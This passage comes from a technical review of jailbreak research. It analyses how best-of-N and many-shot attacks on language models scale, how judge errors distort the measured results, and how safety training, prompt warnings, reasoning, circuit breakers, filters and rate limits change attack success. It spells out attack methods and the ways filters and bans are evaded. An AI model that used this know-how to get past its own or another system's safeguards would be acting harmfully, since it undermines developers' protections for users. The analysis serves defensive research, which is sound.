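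These forecasts are impressive, but the fit used 30,000 responses per request, three times as many as the attack it predicted used. Feng and colleagues used 100. Biroli's result is therefore good evidence about the shape of the curve, but much weaker evidence that a developer could forecast a large attack from a small one.

How a fit treats unbroken requests also matters about as much as the choice of law. An earlier version of Biroli's fit left out requests with fewer than three successes. On the labels that required both judges to agree, it missed by factors of about 1.5 and 1.7, worse than the Beta fit. His final version keeps those requests and uses only the fact that their p must be small.

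Biroli tested his law on a narrow range of cases. He fitted it to five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, but ran the 10,000-attempt test on only two of them. He checked the letter-scrambling attack of Hughes and colleagues on one model, with 100 alterations per request. Barriers again looked normally distributed, but he did not test a forecast to 10,000 attempts for this attack. On 200 HarmBench requests, with Granite Guardian as the judge, his law was off by a factor of 1.3, compared with 1.5 for the Beta fit and 6 for a straight line. Under the stricter labels, so many requests stayed unbroken through 1,950 attempts that every method did similarly well.

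### What a larger benchmark would show

These papers study different attacks. Feng and colleagues draw a new prompt and a new response on each attempt. Halder and colleagues repeatedly send one fixed prompt containing a string computed to defeat refusals. Biroli adds noise to the model's internal numbers. Such a string could give every request a minimum chance of success even if random capitalization does not, so an exponential term in the curve for one attack doesn't rule out a power law for another.

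Biroli directly challenges the interpretation of the exponential term. A benchmark has a finite number of requests, so the share still unbroken is an average of finitely many exponential curves, one for each request. After enough attempts to break nearly every request, the hardest one accounts for almost all of the remaining share, and the curve becomes exponential whatever law the wider population of requests follows. Each random subset of Biroli's 400 requests followed his law until its own hardest request dominated the curve, which happened later in larger subsets.

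An exponential bend alone therefore can't show that a minimum exists. The formula from Halder and colleagues would fit a bend caused by one very hard request, with μ close to that request's p. A larger benchmark could separate the explanations, because they make different predictions about its hardest request:

| Law | Slope as attempts increase | Hardest request in a benchmark ten times larger |
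|---|---|---|
| Power law with b = 0.4 | Settles at 0.4 | About 300 times harder |
| Biroli's law | Keeps rising slowly | About twice as hard |
| Power law with an exponential term | Rises in proportion to the number of attempts | Hardly any harder, once close to the minimum |

The factor of 300 follows from the power-law tail, where the smallest p in a set of K requests is proportional to K^(−1/b). The factor of two uses the barriers that Biroli fitted to Qwen2.5 3B with HarmBench's judge. With those values, the hardest of 400 requests should take around 20,000 attempts to break, and the hardest of 4,000 around 45,000. The two factors are far enough apart that even a rough measurement would be informative, but none of these papers includes one on a benchmark of that size.

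If the slope rises, any fixed-slope forecast will be too low, and 9 of the 12 forecasts by Feng and colleagues were too low. They acknowledge this tendency but leave its cause to future work. Their published figures for random alterations on GPT-4.1 mini imply a slope of roughly 0.5 between 100 and 1,000 attempts under both judges, while the Beta fit gave 0.37 and 0.31. On Llama 3.1 8B, the implied slope is above the fitted one for one judge and slightly below it for the other. This somewhat favours Biroli's view, at least for GPT-4.1 mini, but a slightly inaccurate Beta fit could produce the same errors.

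The size of the benchmark also limits how far any curve can be measured. With 159 requests, the smallest nonzero share that can remain unbroken is one request, or 0.6%. In a simulation with a fixed total of 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated the exponent most precisely by making about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 requests. Most jailbreak benchmarks have far fewer requests, and making more attempts on each one can't fully make up for the shortage.

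### How judge errors distort the tail

Suppose a judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses. An attempt then counts as a failure only if the response is harmless and the judge gets it right, which has probability (1 − f)·(1 − p). Over N attempts, this gives

measured unbroken share = (1 − f)^N × true unbroken share

Since (1 − f)^N is approximately e^(−fN), false flags produce the exponential term in the formula from Halder and colleagues, with μ equal to f. If f is 1 in 1,000, the judge's mistakes alone would cause practically every request to be counted as broken within 10,000 attempts.

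If the judge misses some jailbreaks but catches the same share r of harmful responses on every request, the measured success rate per attempt falls from p to r·p, and the attack appears to need 1/r times as many attempts. A power law keeps its slope but shifts up by a factor of r^(−b). With r = 0.3 and b = 0.4, the measured unbroken share is about 1.6 times the true one.

False flags can be a serious problem, as Biroli's own data show. He had 500 responses from the 3B model labelled by hand, with the judges' verdicts hidden. Only 14% of the responses Granite Guardian flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for HarmBench's classifier. But of the harmful responses that at least one judge had flagged, Granite Guardian caught 85% and HarmBench's classifier caught 30%.

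False flags were worst on the hardest requests, where they matter most. Of 97 hand-checked responses to the 20 hardest requests that only Granite Guardian had flagged, 2 were harmful. With this judge, the curve for the 3B model turned exponential, which Biroli attributes to the hardest request dominating the curve. The arithmetic is correct, but that request's apparent p came mostly from the judge's mistakes. With HarmBench's classifier, all 10,000 attempts failed on five requests, and the exponential turn did not appear. The paper's most striking figure, the slope above 2, also comes from Granite Guardian's verdicts, so the lower but still rising slopes on the 7B model are better evidence for his law.

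The same problem could affect the results of Halder and colleagues, who used Mistral 7B, a small general-purpose model, as a judge. Their curves without the computed string showed no exponential term under this judge, which suggests that false flags are not the whole explanation. But the string might also make harmless responses harder to judge, and stronger attacks would then produce more false flags.

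Hand-checking also found that 3 of 96 responses the judges had passed were harmful. Together, the judges passed about 3.8 million of the experiment's 4 million responses. If 3% of the passed responses were harmful, the judges missed around 120,000 jailbreaks, roughly four times as many as they caught. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on three examples, and the labelling counted partial or degraded answers as harmful. But even the low end of the margin of error, about 1%, implies that the judges missed more jailbreaks than they caught.

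A judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on hard requests. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) found that one specialised classifier had 83.5% precision (the share of its flags that were correct) and caught 97.4% of harmful responses. Three general chat models used as judges had 81% to 94% precision but caught only 6% to 65% of harmful responses. Precision also falls as harmful responses become rarer. If 1 response in 10,000 is harmful and the judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones, about 10 of every 11 flags are false, even if the judge did well on an ordinary test set.

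Researchers disagree about how to correct for responses that the judge wrongly flags as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) multiplies the success rate by the judge's precision, which in one example moves best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least successful. This underestimates success on requests with many flagged responses, since only one of them has to be harmful. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) instead estimates the chance that at least one flagged response is harmful. With this correction, success rates fell considerably in some settings, but repeated sampling still worked much better than a single attempt because most successful runs had produced several harmful responses.

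In an informal manual check, Nguyen and colleagues found that repeating requests without any changes succeeded about 42% of the time, compared with the 50% their automated judge had reported. Most of the effect therefore remains, but the eight-point gap could substantially affect an estimated slope if it comes mainly from the hardest requests.

### Forecasts that use compute or the worst prompt

*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) measures an attacker's budget in computing operations instead of attempts. This allows a comparison of four kinds of attack that use very different amounts of compute per attempt, including one based on repeated sampling. The paper fits a saturating exponential to each attack's success score. This curve has a ceiling, and each additional unit of compute closes a fixed share of the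 remaining gap to it.

A good fit of this kind does not show that the attack has a ceiling, because success under a power law also appears to level off on ordinary axes, even though it never stops rising. Wang and colleagues also found that success depends strongly on the harmful goal, with misinformation generally easier to elicit than other harms. Because goals differ so much, a single saturating exponential could underestimate how much a much larger budget would add. Their curves are more useful for comparing attacks within the budgets tested than for predicting success beyond them.

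A developer may care more about whether any prompt elicits a harmful answer than about how many requests the model still refuses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances and measured each prompt's probability of eliciting a harmful answer. They then used a sample of a few hundred prompts to forecast the highest probability in a set of up to 90,000.

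Their method uses only the ten most dangerous prompts in the sample. It fits a straight line relating their ranks to −log(−log p), where p is a prompt's chance of drawing out the answer, and extends that line to larger numbers of prompts. In effect, −log p for the most dangerous prompt falls as a power law in the number of prompts. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts has a 1 in 22,000 chance of drawing out the answer, so that −log p is 10. With an exponent of 0.2 (chosen for illustration), the most dangerous of 10,000 prompts would have a −log p of about 4, or a chance of nearly 2%.

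The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the team used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the prompts. That method assumes that −log p is log-normal, whereas Biroli's law assumes that p itself is, so its underestimates are not evidence against Biroli's law.

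Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a model's developer can calculate with little compute. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. All the tests drew the sample and the larger set from the same source, so they provide little evidence about attackers who adapt their prompts to the model.

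The method has an advantage that best-of-N forecasts lack. It extrapolates from the prompts with the highest probabilities, which are the easiest to measure.

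## What do mitigations do to the many-shot curve?

The obvious response to many-shot jailbreaking is more safety training. To test whether this training flattens the line or only raises it, Anil and colleagues ran the attack on versions of a model saved at different stages of training.

### Ordinary safety training

The team measured the NLL of insulting answers at five stages of supervised fine-tuning and five stages of reinforcement learning, and the NLL of deceptive answers at three stages of reinforcement learning. In all three cases, the intercept rose and the slope did not fall.

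Anil and colleagues write in the text that training increases the intercept, but in the chart's caption they write that training decreases it. Both statements describe the same upward shift of the line. In the caption, they seem to use "intercept" to mean the probability of a harmful answer, which went down.

Reinforcement learning could also raise the line without making the model safer. It tends to make models more confident, which raises the NLL of any text the model wouldn't have written itself, harmful or not. To check this, the team recalculated the NLL on Claude 2.0 at six temperatures from 0.7 to 1.9. If overconfidence were the main cause, a higher temperature should have undone most of the rise. But the best setting, 1.3, lowered the line by much less than reinforcement learning had raised it.

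Claude 2.0's slope on the malicious-use tests was about 0.08. At that slope, raising the line by 10% means the attacker needs 3.3 times as many examples to reach the same NLL, and raising it by 20% means nearly ten times as many. But adding a second jailbreak to the prompt lowers the line again, so by the same arithmetic the attacker needs fewer examples.

### Training on the attack itself

General safety training contains few prompts that look like a many-shot attack, so the team next trained on the attack directly. In the supervised version, every training prompt ended with a harmless answer. The example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be harmful or harmless, giving eight combinations. The training prompts had 1 to 10 examples, and the test prompts had up to 30. Training continued for about a billion tokens.

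The reinforcement learning version started from a smaller Claude 2.0 model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. It used the usual mix of training prompts, but with attacks of up to 10 examples in place of the prompts that teach harmlessness.

Both versions raised the intercept but barely changed the slope. In the reinforcement learning version, the result was similar even when half of the training prompts were attacks.

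Before supervised training, harmless examples in the prompt made a harmless answer more likely. After enough training, they made no difference because the model already gave harmless answers without them. Harmful examples still made a harmful answer more likely. The training had taught the model to answer harmlessly by default, but not to ignore harmful examples.

Anil and colleagues saw no significant change in the floor, K, either. This evidence is weaker than that for the slope, because a floor is very hard to detect with so few examples. For instance, two invented curves, 500·n^(−0.08) with no floor and 300·n^(−0.149) + 200, agree at 1 example and at 30, and differ by less than 1% in between. But the first keeps falling towards zero, while the second never drops below 200. A test that ends at about 30 examples could easily miss a floor that would matter at 10,000.

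### A small model whose line went flat

Ackerman and Panickssery got a very different result when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. They used about 4,000 training examples, where their pilot runs stopped improving. The attacks showed an assistant answering harmful questions or insulting the user, and each ended with a proper refusal or a polite answer. Half of the attacks used the model's built-in role markers, and half used invented labels. The rest of the data was ordinary conversations and some number-sequence puzzles, which they included to preserve in-context learning.

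They tested the model on four sets of attacks. Two came from the same sources as the training data, and two contained harmful questions from other sources.

| Test set | Before fine-tuning, invented labels | After, invented labels | After, built-in markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, same source as training | −0.022 | −0.013 | −0.011 |
| Harmful questions, second source | −0.003 | +0.003 | +0.010 |
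| Harmful questions, third source | −0.007 | +0.001 | +0.002 |
| Insults, same source as training | −0.013 | +0.005 | +0.001 |

*Slope of the fitted line, from Ackerman and Panickssery. Each has a margin of error of 0.001 or 0.002. A negative slope means that the attack gets stronger with more examples.*

On three of the four sets, extra examples no longer helped the attack, and in some cases they made the harmful answer less likely. The curves also flattened on harmful questions from sources the model had not trained on. The success rates are consistent with the slopes. With the longest prompts and the built-in markers, the share of inappropriate answers fell from about 97% to at most 3% on insults, and from about 45% to 2% on the first set of harmful questions.

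The exception is the first set, where the line got flatter but kept falling. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that jailbreaks on this set start when the NLL per token drops to about 1. They extend the line and expect the fine-tuned model to reach that level at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens.

That projection is very uncertain. The margin of error on the slope alone gives a range of about 240 to 480 examples when extrapolating from the last measured point. The projection depends even more on the NLL threshold at which jailbreaks start. When Ackerman and Panickssery attacked the original model with invented labels, its NLL was already slightly below 1 at 48 examples, yet 99% of its answers were appropriate. If jailbreaks start only below that level, the same slope puts the first ones at more than 10,000 examples. They did not test the projection because they took the model's limit to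 be 8,192 tokens. But Kim and colleagues ran the same model with prompts of 128,000 tokens, so a direct test should be possible.

Flattening the curve would be of little use if the model could no longer learn from its prompt. To test this, the researchers gave the fine-tuned model up to 64 examples, without instructions, each pairing a string of ones and zeros with a matching string of the words "even" and "odd". It did as well as the original model. This is reassuring, but the evidence is narrow because the training data included similar number puzzles.

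Ackerman and Panickssery also checked whether the model now refused too often, using 200 dangerous requests and 200 harmless ones that look dangerous. It refused fewer of the harmless requests than before and at least as many of the dangerous ones. Its score on a standard conversation test barely changed, from 7.85 to 7.73. The only visible drawback was in long, harmless conversations, where language-model judges chose the original model's answers more than twice as often as the new model's. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to a change of style and expect more varied training data to fix it.

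The researchers also tried adding vectors to the model's activations to help it tell its own words from the user's, but the vectors were either too weak to stop the attack or so strong that they disrupted normal in-context learning. In another method, they trained the model to predict the fake assistant's harmful replies as well as the refusal at the end. This made the lines much flatter, but they abandoned this method because the model might have been learning the harmful behaviour.

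### Why the two studies disagree

The amount of training data can't explain the difference, at least not in the obvious way. About 4,000 examples of at most 8,192 tokens each contain at most 33 million tokens, about a thirtieth of what Anil and colleagues used in their supervised run.

The length of the training attacks is a more likely explanation. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with 8 to 65 examples and tested on attacks with up to 48, so they didn't test whether resistance extends to attacks longer than those in training. Anil and colleagues did test this, using attacks up to three times as long as their training attacks.

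But the prompt lengths used in training don't fully explain the result. If the model had learned to resist only those lengths, its line should have become flat up to 10 examples and started falling after that. Anil and colleagues report that the slope hardly changed, and they mention no such bend. Their training seems to have failed to flatten the line even at the lengths it covered.

Research on another attack provides some evidence that training on short attacks can protect against long ones. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) studies computed strings that an attacker adds to the end of a request. Its main result is that to resist strings of length M, it is enough to train on strings of length proportional to √M. Doubling the length of the training strings would then protect against attacks four times as long. The paper supports this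 with a theoretical analysis and experiments on five models. The result on Claude gives no sign that the rule carries over to many-shot prompts. The two results are compatible, since a computed string and a long series of examples probably work differently.

Ackerman and Panickssery's own explanation is that they trained on attacks with invented labels. They write that without these the model does not generalise beyond its training set, but they give no figures for that comparison. The explanation also fits the earlier result poorly, because Anil and colleagues appear to have drawn their training and test prompts from the same sources, so their model had little to generalise to apart from length.

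The difference in measurement probably matters less. Anil and colleagues scored whole answers, while Ackerman and Panickssery averaged over tokens. For answers of similar length, switching between the two measures moves the line up or down without changing its slope, so a flat line stays flat.

The remaining possible explanation is the difference between the models. Llama 3.1 8B is small and had already been through full safety training. Anil and colleagues found steeper lines for larger models in the Claude family, so a small model's line may be easier to flatten. Nobody has repeated the fine-tuning on a large model.

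A single experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers could fine-tune several copies of one long-context model on the same number of tokens, varying the longest attack in the training data (10, 50 or 250 examples, say) and whether the data included invented labels. They could then attack each copy with increasing numbers of examples, up to the most the prompt can hold. If attack length matters, each copy's NLL should stay flat up to the longest attack in its training data and then start to fall. If labels matter, the NLL should stay flat only for the copies trained with them. Repeating the experiment on a larger model would test the effect of size. Researchers should also count successful jailbreaks, because Kim and colleagues saw the NLL fall steadily on a model that almost never complied.

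### Changing the prompt

Developers can also change the model's input instead of the model itself. One simple measure is to stop users from typing the special tokens that mark who is speaking, so that an attacker has to invent other labels. *Role embeddings making authorship more salient to LLMs* explains that Llama's format makes this possible because it reserves those tokens for the role markers.

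Unfamiliar labels did not weaken the attack on Claude 2.0, but they stopped it almost completely on the original Llama 3.1 8B. The exception was insults, where more than half of the attacks still worked. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect this is partly because the model is too weak to make sense of unfamiliar labels. If so, the measure will help less as models improve. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, describes research by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell which found that models can't reliably tell text inside their own role markers from text that a user supplies. Removing the markers is easy, but a model that confuses the roles anyway will still be vulnerable to text that imitates them.

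Anil and colleagues tested two additions to the prompt on Claude 2.0, using 256 harmful questions and attacks with 8 to 205 examples. The first put 20 harmful questions, each with a refusal, before the attack. With 205 harmful examples, this cut the success rate only from 61% to 54%. The second put a warning before the attack and a shorter reminder after the final question, telling the model that it might be facing a trick and was free to refuse. This cut the success rate to 2%, and it worked about as well against shorter attacks.

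(Anil and colleagues say in the main text that these figures are for deception only. In the appendix they say that the questions came from all four categories, which fits better, since the undefended success rate for deception at that length was 73%.)

The warning is the most effective defence in the paper, but the team did not measure its side effects. A model that has just read a warning about tricks may also refuse reasonable requests. The team also did not measure the warning's effect on the NLL, so it isn't clear whether it flattens the line or raises it so far that 205 examples aren't enough for the attack to succeed. The refusal examples have a clearer problem, which is that a fixed set of 20 makes up a smaller share of the prompt as the attack grows. The team considers it impractical to add refusals in proportion.

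The position of the added text may matter more than the amount. Chen and colleagues add a single fixed refusal example after the user's request, whereas 20 refusals placed before the attack had done little. They report that this greatly reduces the success of many-shot and similar attacks on four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without hurting ordinary performance. The warning that worked on Claude 2.0 also included text after the request. Dai and Patel found that harmful examples, too, worked better at the end of a prompt than at the beginning. This favors the defender, because the company that runs the model can always add text after the user's prompt.

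Chen and colleagues' explanation of why this works is less convincing. They tracked two small models' activations at the end of a harmful request and found that, as the number of preceding examples rose from 1 to 16, the activations moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests to that of harmless ones. They interpret this as temporary fine-tuning, in which each harmful example acts like a small training step and the refusal example like a step in the opposite direction.

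The theory offered for the measured drift has two gaps. Its formula averages the training steps over all the examples, so with a fixed step size, adding more examples of the same kind would not increase the shift. But the theory is meant to explain why the shift grows with the number of examples. In the formula, the refusal example also changes the model's activations at the request before it, but in models of this type, later text can't affect the activations of earlier tokens. The refusal must therefore act on what the model computes afterwards, as it starts to answer. These gaps don't count against the defence, which may well work for a simpler reason, such as reminding the model to refuse just before it replies.

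In Anthropic's account, Anil and colleagues call limiting prompt length the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely, but they would rather not take long prompts away from users. Even a limit of 4,000 tokens would not have prevented every attack, because it leaves room for about 12 examples of the length used in the malicious-use tests, which is enough for most of the insult attacks to succeed.

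### Longer reasoning

Another possible defence is to let a reasoning model think for longer before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models. Neither had any training against the many-shot attack.

Most of the many-shot experiments used arithmetic and other mathematics problems, where it is easy to tell whether the attack has worked. The researchers told the model to ignore any text inside a marked part of the prompt, then filled that part with examples of wrong answers, such as the correct answer plus one. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but at any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some cases it rose first, as when the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by seven, which a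 model with very little time to reason couldn't work out.

The results for harmful requests are less encouraging, partly because there was little room for improvement. Many-shot attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time on ordinary misuse requests. When Zaremba and colleagues rephrased the requests in the past tense, the success rate reached 25%, and longer reasoning brought no clear benefit. After reading the responses, they concluded that many of the rephrased requests were ambiguous, so answering them didn't clearly break the rules. This explanation is plausible, because more reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule but can't help much if the rule doesn't settle the case. It also means that the strongest evidence for reasoning as a defence comes from mathematics rather than harmful requests.

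These experiments also can't measure how reasoning affects the slope. A reasoning model writes out its thoughts before it answers, and the probability of a particular answer depends on those thoughts. Computing the NLL would mean averaging over a huge number of possible chains of reasoning, so the researchers counted successes instead. Their charts compare the effect of adding examples, which the attacker controls, with the effect of adding reasoning, which the developer controls. The attacker will eventually reach the limit on prompt length, but the developer has to spend compute on extra reasoning for honest requests too, unless the model can limit it to requests that need it.

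Reasoning helps only if the model has sound information to reason about. In an experiment in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified manipulated images from another model's descriptions. Extra reasoning made no difference when the manipulation had fooled the describing model. The final request in a many-shot prompt remains readable, so this problem may not arise there.

An attacker can also try to make the model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues combined a 64-example attack with text intended to do this. The combination worked considerably better on o1-mini than on the larger o1-preview, though they warn that other wordings might work on o1-preview. Developers can monitor for this attack by looking for answers that the model gave after unusually little reasoning.

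## What would a defence have to change in the best-of-N curve?

A defence can change the distribution across requests of p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, or it can limit the number of attempts. The left-tail theorem from Schaeffer and colleagues predicts how each change to the distribution would affect the curve.

### Three changes to the distribution

A defence that divides every request's per-attempt success probability p by 10 doesn't change the slope of the best-of-N curve. A request's new probability is below x exactly when its old one was below 10x. In a power-law tail, the share of requests with a probability below x is (C/b)·x^b, so the defence multiplies this share by 10^b without changing the exponent b, which sets the slope. The attacker can cancel the defence by making ten times as many attempts, because (1 − p/10)^(10N) almost equals (1 − p)^N when p is small.

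To flatten the curve, a defence has to reduce small probabilities by a larger factor than large ones. Squaring every p would do this, because 1 in 10 becomes 1 in 100, while 1 in 1,000 becomes 1 in a million. The new probability is below x when the old one was below √x, so the share of requests below x becomes proportional to x^(b/2) instead of x^b, which halves the slope. Squaring every p doubles each of Biroli's barriers (−log p), whereas dividing every p by 10 adds 2.3 to each.

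A defence could also reduce p to exactly zero for a share z of the requests. If it does so regardless of their difficulty, the unbroken share becomes z + (1 − z)·U, where U is the unbroken share without the defence. This never drops below z, however many attempts the attacker makes.

The table applies each change to the Beta(0.4, 4) distribution:

| Attempts | No defence | Every p divided by 10 | Every p squared | p = 0 for half the requests |
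|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 0.9% | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 40.7% | 8.1% | 13.6% | 20.4% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 39.9% | 36.0% | 36.8% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | 73.5% | 57.2% | 44.7% |
| 10,000 | 95.8% | 89.4% | 72.5% | 47.9% |

*Expected share of requests broken.*

Dividing by 10 looks like the best defence at one attempt and the worst from 100 attempts onwards. This is a good reason to report failure rates at several attempt budgets, as Nguyen and colleagues advise.

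Ten times as many attempts may not cost an attacker much. Hughes and colleagues spent $9 making 100 attempts on GPT-4o and succeeded on about half of the requests, so 1,000 attempts would cost at most about $90 at the same prices. An attacker can also offset a tenfold increase in the attempts needed by combining attacks. When the team put optimised text before each request, success on GPT-4o rose from 86% to 97%. For speech requests to two Gemini models, similar additions cut the attempts needed by a factor of more than 200 on average.

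A defence can protect a request against any number of attempts only if p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is exactly zero, and no experiment can confirm that it is. Against an attacker who can make only a realistic number of attempts, though, a p of 1 in a billion protects the request practically as well as a p of zero.

### What safety training changes

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli fitted barriers to two versions of Qwen2.5 7B, a base model and one with instruction and safety training. The barrier averaged 0.72 in the base model, with a standard deviation of 0.32, and 4.40 in the trained one, with a standard deviation of 1.76. For a typical request, p therefore fell from 49% to 1.2%, a factor of 40. For a request two standard deviations harder than average, it fell from 26% to about 1 in 2,750, a factor of 700.

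Training therefore did more than divide every p by the same number. The average barrier grew about sixfold and the spread grew between five- and sixfold, roughly as if training had multiplied every barrier by the same factor. Such a change flattens the best-of-N curve.

The evidence covers only one pair of models, and two fitted distributions can't show whether each request's barrier grew in proportion. Biroli also chose the strength of the random noise separately for each model, so the two may not have faced equally strong attacks. The barriers also depend on verdicts from Granite Guardian, the judge whose flags were mostly wrong on the 3B model.

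Biroli concludes that defenders should aim for barriers whose heights vary widely across requests, rather than high barriers of about the same height. A large enough attack gets past any fixed height, and if all the barriers are similar, it gets past nearly all of them at about the same budget. A wide spread leaves some requests with barriers far above the average, but it also leaves others far below it.

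Suppose two models both have a median p of 1%, with barrier spreads of 0.5 and 1.5. With 10 attempts, the attack breaks 11% of requests on the first model and 19% on the second. After 100 attempts, the rates are about equal (63% and 60%). After 1,000 attempts, 0.2% of requests remain unbroken on the first model and 6.3% on the second.

The argument holds for a fixed average barrier, but a defender doesn't have to keep the average fixed and would do better to raise the hardest barriers without lowering the others. The argument also gives every request equal weight, but a wide spread is a bad choice if the requests with low barriers include the most dangerous ones.

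The barriers also differ in composition. In Biroli's model, part of a request's barrier is the same for every alteration and the rest depends on the alteration. The fixed part averages 2.68 out of a total of 3.03 on Google's Gemma 2 9B, but only 0.47 out of 2.75 on Llama 3.1 8B. The most favourable alteration of a typical request would therefore succeed about 7% of the time on Gemma and 63% of the time on Llama. This difference doesn't show up in the best-of-N curve, but it would matter if an attacker reused a prompt that had worked.

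### Circuit breakers

Hughes and colleagues broke 52% of requests on a Llama model defended by circuit breakers, compared with 94% on the ordinary model, so the unbroken share was eight times larger with the defence. If circuit breakers had divided every p by the same factor, and the tail exponent were 0.4, that factor would have to be about 180.

Circuit breaking probably changed p by different factors for different requests. In an online comment on the work, one of its authors wrote that circuit breaking changes the exponent "a bit" compared with ordinary Llama 3. That comparison is shaky because regrading probably distorted the ordinary model's curve at large N. The protected model's unusual ranking of requests by difficulty is better evidence, since dividing every p by the same number would have left the ranking unchanged.

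The team also attacked Cygnet, Gray Swan's commercial system, which combines circuit breakers with undisclosed defences. Their attack success rate reached 67% after they adjusted the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. Because of that adjustment, the figure doesn't show that Cygnet is weaker than circuit breakers alone. The attack still failed on a substantial share of requests against both defences, but neither defence showed a limit on the success rate that more attempts could not exceed.

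### Filters on requests and answers

If an altered request passes a filter with probability g, and the model then gives a harmful answer with probability h, the attempt succeeds with probability g·h. A filter with the same g for every request lowers the curve without changing its slope. A filter that is strictest on the requests the model already resists best flattens the curve. If a filter blocks every version of a request, g is zero for that request and no number of attempts will succeed.

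Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, tested filters on open models with 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, random text alterations succeeded on 89 requests without a defence and on 16 with Llama Guard 3, a classifier that screens requests before the model answers them. The classifier was much less effective when the attack reworded requests instead of scrambling letters, reducing successes only from 69 to 52.

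Another filter tidied capitals, spacing and unusual characters before passing the request to a classifier called WildGuard. The success rate was 56% of the undefended rate with one attempt, but 88% with 100 attempts. The first change in the table above would have roughly this effect, since dividing every p in the Beta example by 1.8 gives ratios of 56% with one attempt and 91% with 100. The tidying was meant to turn the altered versions of a request back into one text, but all 100 versions were still different afterwards, so each gave the attacker a new chance to get past the classifier.

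A third defence, SemanticSmooth, paraphrases the request five times and takes a vote. Against a stronger attack that disguises the request, it cut single-attempt success on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B from about 50% to 33%. But within 100 attempts, the attack broke only two fewer requests on one model and four fewer on the other. SemanticSmooth worked much better on Gemma 2 9B, where the number of requests broken within 100 attempts fell from 97 to 54.

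Randomness in the filter itself also helps the attacker. In a defence called SAGE, the model under attack judges the request and answers it in a single response, so its judgement can change from one attempt to the next. SelfDefend asks a separate model instead, at a temperature of 0, which makes the verdict on any given prompt nearly constant. Zhang and colleagues sent one disguised prompt per request 100 times, first with the target model at temperature 1 and then at temperature 0:

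| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 → 83 | 97 → 74 | 98 → 86 |
| SAGE | 59 → 16 | 12 → 0 | 17 → 1 |
| SelfDefend | 21 → 13 | 21 → 17 | 20 → 16 |

*Requests broken, out of 100, with the target model at temperature 1 and then 0, from Zhang and colleagues.*

Removing the randomness made SAGE far stronger but changed SelfDefend much less. The pattern was similar but less certain on the larger Llama 3.3 70B. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers should screen requests in a separate step that always gives the same prompt the same verdict. They did not measure how much delay this step would add or how many harmless requests it would block. It protects only against repeats of the same prompt, since an altered prompt can get a different verdict.

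The same experiments show that a per-attempt rate can mislead. On Gemma, SAGE stopped 99.8% of attempts and Llama Guard stopped 95.6%, but the attack succeeded on 12 requests under SAGE and 10 under Llama Guard. SAGE's roughly 20 failures were spread over those 12 requests, while Llama Guard's were concentrated on a few. An attacker needs only one success per request, so SAGE's much lower failure rate did not reduce the number of requests broken.

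Filters that check the model's answer have an advantage against best-of-N. Scrambling a request produces thousands of different inputs, but a harmful answer should look much the same whichever input produced it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an Anthropic system that filters both inputs and outputs, using classifiers trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The output filter checks the answer as the model writes it and stops many known attacks, including many-shot jailbreaking. The input filter blocks attempts to get around the output filter.

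A later version, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026), compares each answer with the conversation that led to it. It also screens all traffic with classifiers that need little computation and sends only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that need more. This cut computation to a fortieth of a baseline version's, and the system refused 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions with as much detail as an undefended model would give.

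That is good evidence against a universal jailbreak, but a best-of-N curve measures success on individual questions. An attack that fails on one of the eight questions could still succeed on the other seven, and an attacker may need only one answer. The author who commented on circuit breakers also expected input and output classifiers to change the slope significantly. The WildGuard result shows that a weak input filter may not, and the constitutional classifiers' results don't establish whether strong classifiers would.

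According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, classifiers screen prompts to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for topics such as biology and cybersecurity. The system can refuse a flagged prompt or pass it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Using the weaker model may not lower the chance of a harmful answer, but it should make any such answer less useful.

### Rate limits and bans

The left-tail theorem assumes that the attacker can keep making independent attempts. A company that runs its own model can restrict this by limiting how many prompts each account sends. With a limit of 100 a day, 10,000 attempts at one request would take an account 100 days.

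A company can also ban accounts that repeatedly trigger its filter. Suppose the filter flags half of all attempts and the company bans an account after three flags. An account then lasts about six attempts, so making 10,000 would take roughly 1,700 accounts. The curve keeps its shape, but the attacker now needs new accounts to keep trying. The protection this gives depends on how hard it is to open an account and how well the company can link accounts that belong to the same person.

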